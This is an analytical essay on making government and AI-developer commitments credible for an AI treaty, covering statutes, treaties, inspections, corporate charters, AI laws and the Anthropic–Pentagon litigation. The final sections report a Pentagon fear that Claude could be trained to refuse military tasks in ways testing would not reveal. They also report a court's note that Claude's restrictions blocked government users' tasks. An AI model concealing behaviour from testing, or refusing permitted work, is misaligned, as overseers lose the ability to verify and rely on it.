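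The White House promise not to use vaccination programs for spying was a policy statement. An executive order has more legal force because it is an instruction to officials, but it does not bind the president. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had read secret Justice Department opinions, disclosed one containing the statement that "an executive order cannot limit a President". According to the opinion, a president who departs from an order has modified or waived it and does not have to issue a new one. A foreign government could therefore read a published order and be wrong about which rules were in force.

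A statute is harder to undo. Repealing one takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. But government lawyers can weaken a statute by reinterpreting it in secret. Torture was already a federal crime in 2002, when the Justice Department secretly defined it so narrowly that the CIA could waterboard prisoners.

### Why a treaty may bind less than a statute

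Treaties and statutes have equal rank in American courts, so if they conflict, judges apply the later one. For example, an 1880 treaty with China let the United States restrict the arrival of Chinese laborers but promised that those already in the country could leave and return. In 1888 Congress canceled the certificates that allowed them to come back. Chae Chan Ping, who had lived in San Francisco for 12 years, arrived with a valid certificate a week after the law took effect, and officials refused to let him land. In 1889 the Supreme Court agreed that the law broke the treaty but still enforced the law.

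If a later statute conflicts with a treaty, American judges will not enforce the treaty duty, but the United States still owes that duty to the other country under international law. Some other constitutions give treaties more force. Dutch courts, for example, must set aside a statute that conflicts with certain kinds of treaty provisions.

U.S. presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. When Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, several members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty on his own authority. A president cannot repeal a statute alone, so a promise in a statute may last longer than the same promise in a treaty.

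Congress has tried to make it harder for presidents to withdraw from treaties. In 2019 it required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which had allowed observation flights since 2002. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but it is unclear whether the courts would enforce it. A treaty partner would be safer if a statute also put the treaty's duties into American law, because a president who left the treaty would still have to obey the statute.

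### A promise that binds without a treaty

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but in 1974 its president and other officials said publicly that the tests planned for that summer would be the last in the atmosphere. The court held in the Nuclear Tests cases that these statements legally bound France because it had made them publicly and intended to be bound, even though nobody had formally accepted them or given anything in return. The court therefore decided, by nine votes to six, that the applicants had got what they wanted and there was nothing left to rule on.

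France has not tested in the atmosphere since the International Court of Justice's 1974 judgment. It had good reasons to stop anyway because it could test underground, so the case does not prove that the law restrained it. When France resumed underground testing in 1995 after a pause, New Zealand went back to the court. The court refused to reopen the case because the 1974 judgment covered only atmospheric tests.

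The United States or China could use this form to promise, for instance, never to use AI inspections to collect intelligence. The promise would need precise wording and a clear statement that it was legally binding. Even so, the court might be cautious. In 1986 it declined to treat a remark by Mali's president as binding, partly because Mali and its neighbor could have made an ordinary agreement. Neither country accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so each would also have to agree in advance to let it hear disputes about the promise.

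### The American ban on torture

Two days after taking office in January 2009, President Obama signed an executive order that limited all American interrogators to the methods in a published army manual, with an exception for ordinary law enforcement. The order also closed the CIA's prisons and gave the International Committee of the Red Cross access to prisoners held in armed conflicts. Any later president could have revoked the order. In 2015 Congress put the interrogation limits and Red Cross access into a statute, through an amendment that the Senate had approved by 78 votes to 21.

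In January 2017, journalists obtained a draft order that would have revoked Obama's order and started a review of whether to reopen CIA prisons. President Trump had said he thought torture worked. He never signed the draft, and if he had, the statute would still have limited interrogators to the manual. The statute may not be the only reason those limits stayed in place, because Trump's defense secretary, James Mattis, also opposed torture and Trump said he would defer to him. But Trump could have replaced Mattis far more easily than he could have changed the statute.

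The manual's full text is public. The Pentagon can rewrite it but has to publish changes 30 days before they take effect, and the law requires regular reviews to ensure that the methods do not involve force or the threat of force. One appendix still lets interrogators isolate some prisoners and limit them to four hours of sleep a night. Congress did not write the closure of the CIA's prisons into the statute, so a president could reverse the closure without Congress.

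This law gives foreigners the same protection as Americans, which makes it more useful to a treaty partner than most laws. Outside checking is weaker than it looks, because the Red Cross normally reports in confidence to the government holding the prisoners, and other states learn little unless someone leaks its findings.

The law is weakest on remedies. It gives prisoners no new right to sue, and courts have dismissed cases such as Khaled el-Masri's to protect state secrets. In 2017, two former prisoners and the family of a man who had died in CIA custody obtained a settlement from the two psychologists who had designed the interrogation program, not from the government. Officials who torture can go to prison under the older criminal law, but in 2012 the Justice Department closed its investigation of two deaths in CIA custody without charging anyone. The main penalty the government would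 face for a breach is that allies would withhold help, and no American law imposes that penalty.

### Surveillance safeguards for foreigners

Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, is the basis of the data arrangement that the EU accepted after Schrems II. The order lists the purposes for which agencies may intercept communications and requires the interception to be necessary and proportionate. These limits protect people of every nationality.

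Under the order, the attorney general also set up a Data Protection Review Court by regulation. Its judges come from outside the government, and the attorney general can dismiss them during their terms only for reasons such as misconduct. They can order an intelligence agency to delete data. The person who complained is told that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a suitable remedy, but not which.

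The complaints system covers only countries that the attorney general has designated, including the EU's members, Britain and Switzerland. Chinese citizens therefore cannot use it, although an AI agreement would need such a remedy most for China. Washington could offer China a similar system for complaints about inspections.

For outside checking, the order relies partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five seats that can examine secret programs. The order asks the board to review how the agencies apply the new rules and whether the complaints system works. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving only one member, two short of a quorum. A federal judge ruled that May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The partner had lost much of its ability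 to find out whether officials were following the surveillance order, even though the order's text had not changed.

The French politician Philippe Latombe had already asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's approval of data transfers under the new system. The court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025. It judged the American safeguards as they stood when the Commission approved them in July 2023, so it did not consider the removals. BCLP's *The EU-US Data Privacy Framework survives an annulment challenge* explains that the Commission can keep reviewing the arrangement as American law changes.

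Latombe appealed on October 31. His four grounds, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), read much like an attack on a weak self-binding commitment. He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the American judges do not make them independent enough, and that a body created without a statute is not a tribunal "established by law". He also objects that agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Finally, he objects that the president can secretly update the list of purposes for this collection, so Europeans cannot be sure they have read the whole rule.

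Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, considered the arrangement vulnerable to political shifts in Washington. That seems right, since a president can revoke the order with a signature. But unlike the torture statute, the order has American companies depending on it. If a president revoked it, the Commission could withdraw its approval, and the companies would lose the legal basis many of them use to handle European data. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) warns that even the appeal could have major implications for them. A foreign government has little influence over an American president, but it can give American companies a stake in the promise being kept.

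### How exemptions undo a promise

The Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the strongest inspection rules of any arms treaty. Asada's *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection at any site. The treaty organization's 41-member council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but at least 31 members must vote to do so, which means an absence has the same effect as a vote for the inspection.

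The United States had asked for even more in 1984, when Vice President George H. W. Bush went to Geneva to propose inspections at any time and place with no right of refusal. But in 1998 Congress wrote into law the two exemptions that Senator Helms had demanded, and both are still in the U.S. Code. One lets the president refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States", and the other requires samples to stay in the country. Presidents can also reject individual inspectors, and no court may review that decision.

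The 1998 law does well on the tests of public text and difficulty of repeal, but a formal promise is worth little if the same law lets the president set aside its most important part. Mian quotes John Gee, then deputy head of the treaty organization, who said that the American conditions appeared "prima facie to be contrary to the provisions of the convention".

Inspectors carry their own analysis equipment, so they rarely need to send a sample away. But Smithson's *Still Rudderless* points out that the equipment's database of chemicals was incomplete and that governments had insisted on limiting what it could do, so an outside laboratory might provide the strongest evidence of a secret weapon, especially one as unfamiliar as Russia's new nerve agents. American officials suggested analyzing samples in a mobile laboratory donated by the United States, but Smithson doubted that other governments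 would trust its analysis of an American sample.

The Clinton administration accepted the exemptions as part of a deal to get the treaty through the Senate, not because the organizations with the most to hide had demanded them. The chemical industry had not asked for them, according to Smithson, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had already accepted the convention's inspection rules. But some members of Congress still feared that inspections would expose military and business secrets. The administration argued that the power to refuse an inspection was harmless because no president would use it. Senator Pete Domenici replied that in that case the provision "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead".

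At least one country, India, copied the American exemptions. Its *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* lets the government refuse an inspection that it considers to be against the country's national security or economic interests. This power is narrower than the American one because it covers only chemical weapons production facilities, but it adds economic reasons. The act's chapter on *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture* also bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside India. Tucker wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* in 2001 that Russia had also taken steps to copy the exemptions. Smithson reported that two countries she did not name had told the head of the treaty organization that they would copy the ban on exporting samples.

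India might have wanted such a law anyway, since most governments would like to limit inspections. But its ban on exporting samples closely resembles the American one and came less than two years later, so imitation is the most likely explanation. Russia and South Korea also followed the American example in smaller disputes, repeating almost word for word the reasons American officials had given for restricting the tagging and sampling of munitions.

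Other countries weakened the inspections without an American example to follow. Germany, France and Japan pressed for a rule letting hosts copy inspectors' notebooks, which Smithson feared would discourage inspectors from writing down their suspicions. China, India, Iran and Russia were among the states arguing that nobody could demand a challenge inspection until all consultations had failed, although the treaty does not say so.

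When a country's own law lets it refuse inspections, other states also learn less from a refusal. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that another country is hiding chemical weapons, and that country then turns inspectors away. Suppose also that a guilty country would do this 90 percent of the time. If an innocent country would do it only 5 percent of the time, because refusing is a clear breach, the refusal raises the estimate to about 82 percent. But if innocent countries have given themselves a legal right to refuse and use it 40 percent of the time to protect ordinary secrets, the estimate rises only to 36 percent.

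By 2005 no member had requested a challenge inspection, so no president had needed to decide whether to block one. Tucker noted that the United States had publicly accused Iran of making chemical weapons but had never requested an inspection there. He thought it might have feared revealing its intelligence or prompting Iran to request an inspection in return. The exemption gave the United States another reason for caution, because it would have had little basis to object if Iran refused on the same grounds.

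A loophole in a statute is as hard to repeal as the rest of it. Tucker expected conservatives in Congress to resist any change and suggested that President Bush could promise not to use the power to refuse inspections. A later president could have ignored that promise because it would have been a policy statement. An American law to carry out an AI agreement would also have to pass Congress, so Chinese negotiators would be wise to ask for the draft before signing.

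### What a government without independent courts can offer

A Chinese statute would not reassure Washington much, because the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts. China's treaty promises have a similar weakness if they lack outside checks. In the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms and its own courts for 50 years after the 1997 handover. The declaration was public and registered with the United Nations as a treaty, but it gave no outside court the power to settle disputes, and the joint committee that discussed its implementation closed at the start of 2000. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the declaration no longer had practical significance, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. Britain considers the law a breach of the declaration, which China denies.

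Authoritarian governments can instead offer commitments that do not depend on their own judges, such as foreign inspection. China declared former chemical weapons production facilities after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that inspectors had visited and closed them by early 1998. Russian officials helped inspectors repair equipment and volunteered extra documents, while the United States consistently got the lowest of the inspectors' three grades for cooperation.

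Some American obstacles to inspection exist because the law protects people's rights. For example, the government must ask a site's owner for consent to an inspection and may need a warrant if the owner refuses. A ruler who does not need consent can let inspectors into a factory sooner, but can also shut them out more quickly. Politeness to inspectors does not prove compliance either, since Russia had denied developing its new nerve agents.

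A government can also deposit something valuable with a third party and agree to forfeit it after a breach. Iran did this in 1981, when it settled its dispute with the United States over the embassy hostages. Neither country trusted the other's courts, so they set up a tribunal in The Hague with Iranian, American and neutral judges. Iran put $1 billion into an account in a Dutch bank to pay successful American claimants, and promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Americans eventually received more than $2 billion. Iran stopped keeping the account at the agreed level in the 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had broken its promise.

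The lower the chance of detection, the larger a deposit has to be. Suppose that cheating on an AI agreement would be worth $10 billion to a state if nobody noticed, and that the state would gain nothing and lose its deposit if it were caught. A deposit of about $1.1 billion would make cheating unprofitable if the chance of detection were 90 percent, but the deposit would have to exceed $23 billion if the chance were 30 percent. China might fear that a Western bank would keep its money for an unrelated reason, since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. A neutral holder, or equal deposits by both sides, might reduce that fear.

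Technical limits make a promise physically difficult to break. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months. Iran still exceeded the limits after Washington withdrew, but they ensured that other governments would have some warning. Two countries could similarly store surplus AI chips in buildings with two locks, one controlled by each side. Either country could break in, but the other would know at once and have time to respond while the chips were being installed.

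However independent American courts are, China has reason to ask for deposits and technical limits from the United States too, because a president can leave a treaty without the consent of Congress or the courts. If the United States had deposited chips under a Chinese lock, a president who left the treaty would still have to break the lock to get them back.

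## How an AI developer can bind itself in law

An AI treaty would mostly limit work that private companies do. Even if Washington bound itself firmly, a foreign government would still need to know whether a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable models, can make a promise that its managers will keep under pressure from investors or rivals. The six tests for a government's promise also apply to a company's, but a company may have to keep its promise even when its own government opposes it.

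### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of protection. According to the Cato Institute, a company would set up internal controls to monitor its models, give a team the power to make those controls work, and hire an outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's board would oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

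The accord does not oblige any company to do this. In its main sentence, the signers "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* applies the standard of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The essay's author, who worked on such agreements, writes that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could show that a company had broken them. The accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards.

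The four layers might be effective if companies adopted them, since an auditor could find a weak control before it caused harm. But a company could believe for years that it should hire an auditor and never hire one. An outsider would have no definite duty to verify or monitor, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalty.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the Cato Institute reports an argument that the agency could punish AI companies for breaking public commitments. There is a precedent in privacy law. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

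That precedent also shows how slow the method is. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it has to obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it. It would also have to show that the company made a definite claim that mattered to consumers, which is hard with a statement of belief. The president also has a lot of influence over the agency. Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The Cato Institute warns that the accord invites abuse because it sets no clear limits on how the government may punish companies.

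A company can also avoid the charge of deception by announcing that it has changed its mind before it acts.

### What Anthropic has promised

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and lasted less than two and a half years. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023. Anthropic did not need any outsider's approval to remove the pledge.

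Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made new promises on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a federal law with five elements, including mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. He also describes steps Anthropic has already taken, which he calls "voluntary and unilateral," and says the company hopes to formalize them over time.

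Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company also requires its most sensitive models to run on computers with tightly restricted access. It is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei, the company's CEO, wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

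No court could order Anthropic to keep to any of this. Outsiders can hardly check whether it does, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. However, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is a good reason to believe the delay is real, but it does not oblige the company to delay again.

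Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei argued a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost, because investors had already read about the delay in the prospectus and index funds had to buy the stock that day.

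For a treaty partner, the most useful step is embedding evaluators, which Amodei first promised in September. Under the terms described in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavorable.

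METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October and reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers cannot tell whether all the redactions protected real secrets. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

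Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic says it wants a law to do this, but its proposals have differed. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that leaked in October after Anthropic had shown it to congressional staff. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei proposed in his November essay to leave states free to go further in most areas. An Anthropic employee said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

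### Promises that someone else can enforce

The promises a company can make differ mainly in who can change them and who can enforce them.

| Instrument | Example | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The White House accord | The company | Nobody directly, though the FTC might try |
| Safety policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | The same, unless a statute covers it |
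| Contract | Anthropic's limits on military use | The parties together | Normally only the parties |
| Charter or trust | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Directors and stockholders, within set rules | Trustees and some stockholders |
| Undertaking to a state | OpenAI's terms with Delaware and California | The company, if the attorney general accepts | The attorney general |
| Statute | California's frontier AI law | The legislature | Usually the attorney general |

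A contract is a limited commitment because the parties can agree to end it. If a developer promised an evaluator access for five years, the two could agree to end the arrangement after one year, and a foreign government would have no say.

An AI developer can use its charter to change who runs the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance stockholders' profits against a stated public purpose. But only stockholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic also created a trust to choose a majority of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but in 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. These arrangements make it easier for directors to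 keep a costly promise, but do not require them to.

State attorneys general supervise charities' assets, so they had more power over OpenAI, which began as a charity. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to let its nonprofit parent keep appointing the company's directors so that Delaware and California would not oppose turning its business into a public benefit corporation. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its stockholders' returns. A safety committee of the nonprofit can also stop a model's release.

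These terms are stronger than a pledge because OpenAI cannot change them on its own without risking a lawsuit. But the committee can stop a release and doesn't have to. Delaware and California also could not demand the same of Google or Meta, because those companies were never charities.

### What the statutes add

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law makes a developer's own framework legally binding, but the developer may still rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

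The company also chooses which document the law covers. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A treaty partner checking Anthropic's legal obligations would need to read the Frontier Compliance Framework, even if the Responsible Scaling Policy were better known.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would go further than these two states' laws by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

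A law can also let the people it protects enforce it, without waiting for an official to act. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, for example, lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 depending on how blameworthy the company was. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. This method would work less well for AI safety, because an unsafe training run may harm nobody in particular until it is too late to sue.

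The European Union's AI Act has the largest fines. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe. This gives an American company a reason to keep its word even if its own government does not care. But the act does not cover AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, which are the systems a treaty partner would fear most.

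### Turning "should" into "shall"

The accord's recommendation of an outside auditor would be easy to turn into a duty. An enforceable version might read:

> The company shall give an auditor approved by the Department of Commerce continuous access to its training records, computing logs and technical staff. The auditor shall report to the department every 90 days on whether the company has followed its published safety controls. The company may withhold parts of the report from the public only to protect security or trade secrets, and shall not withhold anything from the department. If the company denies the auditor access for more than five working days, it shall forfeit $3 billion and stop training frontier models until access resumes.

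Under this clause, the auditor can verify the company's declarations against its computing logs, and the department can monitor compliance from one report to the next. The clause is enforceable because it specifies what counts as a breach and what the consequences are. A treaty could also require the department to pass the reports to a foreign inspectorate.

The expected forfeit must be larger than the gain from a breach. Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by secretly breaking the rule, would keep the gain even if caught, and has an 80 percent chance of being caught. The forfeit must then exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.8, or $2.5 billion. A 3 percent fine on a company with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion. Its expected cost is $1.2 billion, which would leave the developer $800 million better off on average. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, the state would have to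 prove more than 2,500 violations for the penalty to exceed $2.5 billion.

A much smaller forfeit is enough if the regulator can also take away the gain, as the earlier example of a state's deposit assumed. If a developer caught in breach had to delete the model it had trained, any forfeit above $500 million would make the breach unprofitable, and the $1.5 billion fine would be more than enough. The FTC ordered this kind of remedy in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models built with its users' pictures. Even after deleting a forbidden model, an AI developer could keep some of what its researchers had learned from it.

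A developer could not simply write the $3 billion into a private contract with its auditor. American courts enforce an agreed payment for breach only if it is a reasonable estimate of the other party's loss. They do not enforce a larger sum meant to frighten a party into performing, because contract law is meant to compensate people and leaves punishment to the state. An auditor shut out for a month might lose a few million dollars in fees. The $3 billion was calculated from the developer's gain, so a court would very probably call it a penalty.

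If the developer put the money in escrow, a third party's account like the one Iran funded in 1981, the auditor or regulator would not have to collect from a company that was bankrupt or unwilling to pay. The developer would have to go to court to get the money back, though the court could still decide that the forfeit was a penalty and return it. With a bond, an insurer promises to pay if the developer breaks the rule. The insurer then has its own reason to check on the developer, and it would charge a careless developer more.

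A legislature can avoid the rule on penalties by requiring the bond by statute, since statutes may punish within constitutional limits. In the United States, a coal company must post a bond before it opens a surface mine, and regulators can use the money if the company does not restore the land. Congress could require a similar bond before a developer trains a frontier model.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

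Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because its rivals might not pause. All the leading developers could address this by promising each other to pause, but such a promise could be illegal.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output. If restricting output is the agreement's only purpose, it is automatically illegal, and the companies cannot defend it by showing that it had benefits. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts instead weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. An American company may therefore delay its own model for six weeks, but two companies that agree to delay their models could face prosecution.

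Companies that agree to slow down might be liable even if their motive is safety. In 1978 a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. Holland & Knight thinks companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own development schedule. That would protect them from a lawsuit, but it would not assure any of them that the others were slowing down.

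Existing antitrust exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of the antitrust rules. The only firm promise in the White House accord is to meet regularly about standards, which brings competitors together without settling how closely they may coordinate.

A statute requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 days would avoid the problem, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Companies may also lobby together for such a statute. China has a practical reason to ask Washington for legislation, because American developers may be legally unable to make each other the promises that would make a voluntary slowdown last.

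### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The hardest test of a developer's promise comes when its own government wants it broken. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to do more with it than other customers could, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

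In the fall of 2025, the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic's weakened safety policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March the department formally excluded Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defense work.

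The department argued that it, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. It also feared that Anthropic might train future versions of Claude to refuse military tasks in ways that testing would not reveal. Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. It also offered to help the department switch to another supplier. An army needs to know that its equipment will work, but the department could have met that need by accepting the offer.

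On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing the government and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic had secret access to the copies of Claude that the military was running. The judge noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat.

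The department had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that exclusion. The court upheld it two to one on September 25. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

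The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) adds that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Judge Lin had given little weight to one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. The two courts also disagreed about the department's motive. The D.C. Circuit judges thought it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

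Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute. Otherwise the government could exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

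On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

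Anthropic kept this promise under heavy pressure, which is better evidence of its credibility than a new pledge would be. It could also afford to keep it, having raised $81 billion in its stock market listing that November. A smaller developer might have given in.

But Anthropic's promise did little to restrain the government. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A statute against mass surveillance with AI would have bound the department whichever model it bought, because such surveillance would no longer have been one of the "lawful uses" it was demanding.

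The Washington ruling could also affect an AI treaty. If a developer trained its models to refuse work that the treaty prohibited, the Pentagon might be able to exclude that developer, on the majority's reading, for manipulating its product. Congress would have to rule this out in the law implementing the treaty.

### What a foreign government would see

Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would not reassure a Chinese official, because it protects only Americans. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's limits as part of a "carefully constructed protective layer" around its work for the military. This description is too dismissive, because Anthropic gave up government business to keep those limits. The limit on autonomous weapons does benefit foreigners, since it applies whoever the target is.

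Chinese developers have less room to refuse their government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. It also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, and lawyers disagree about how much help the agencies can demand. A Chinese company could hardly test this by suing its country's defense ministry and publishing the arguments, as Anthropic did in the United States. US officials might therefore give less weight to a Chinese developer's promise, even if they thought its managers were sincere.

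The US government can also compel companies in secret. In 2007, Yahoo challenged an order to hand over foreign users' communications. The government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost before a secret court in 2008. The public did not learn of the threat until 2014. An American developer has a better chance of resisting than a Chinese one, but a foreign government may not find out whether the developer succeeded.

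A company can more easily refuse a government request if it is technically unable to comply. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, because Apple had designed the phone so that the company could not simply open it. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. An AI developer could encrypt its inspection records with two keys and give one to each country's inspectors. Neither government could then force the company to hand over readable copies of the old records, though it could still order the company to build the next system differently.
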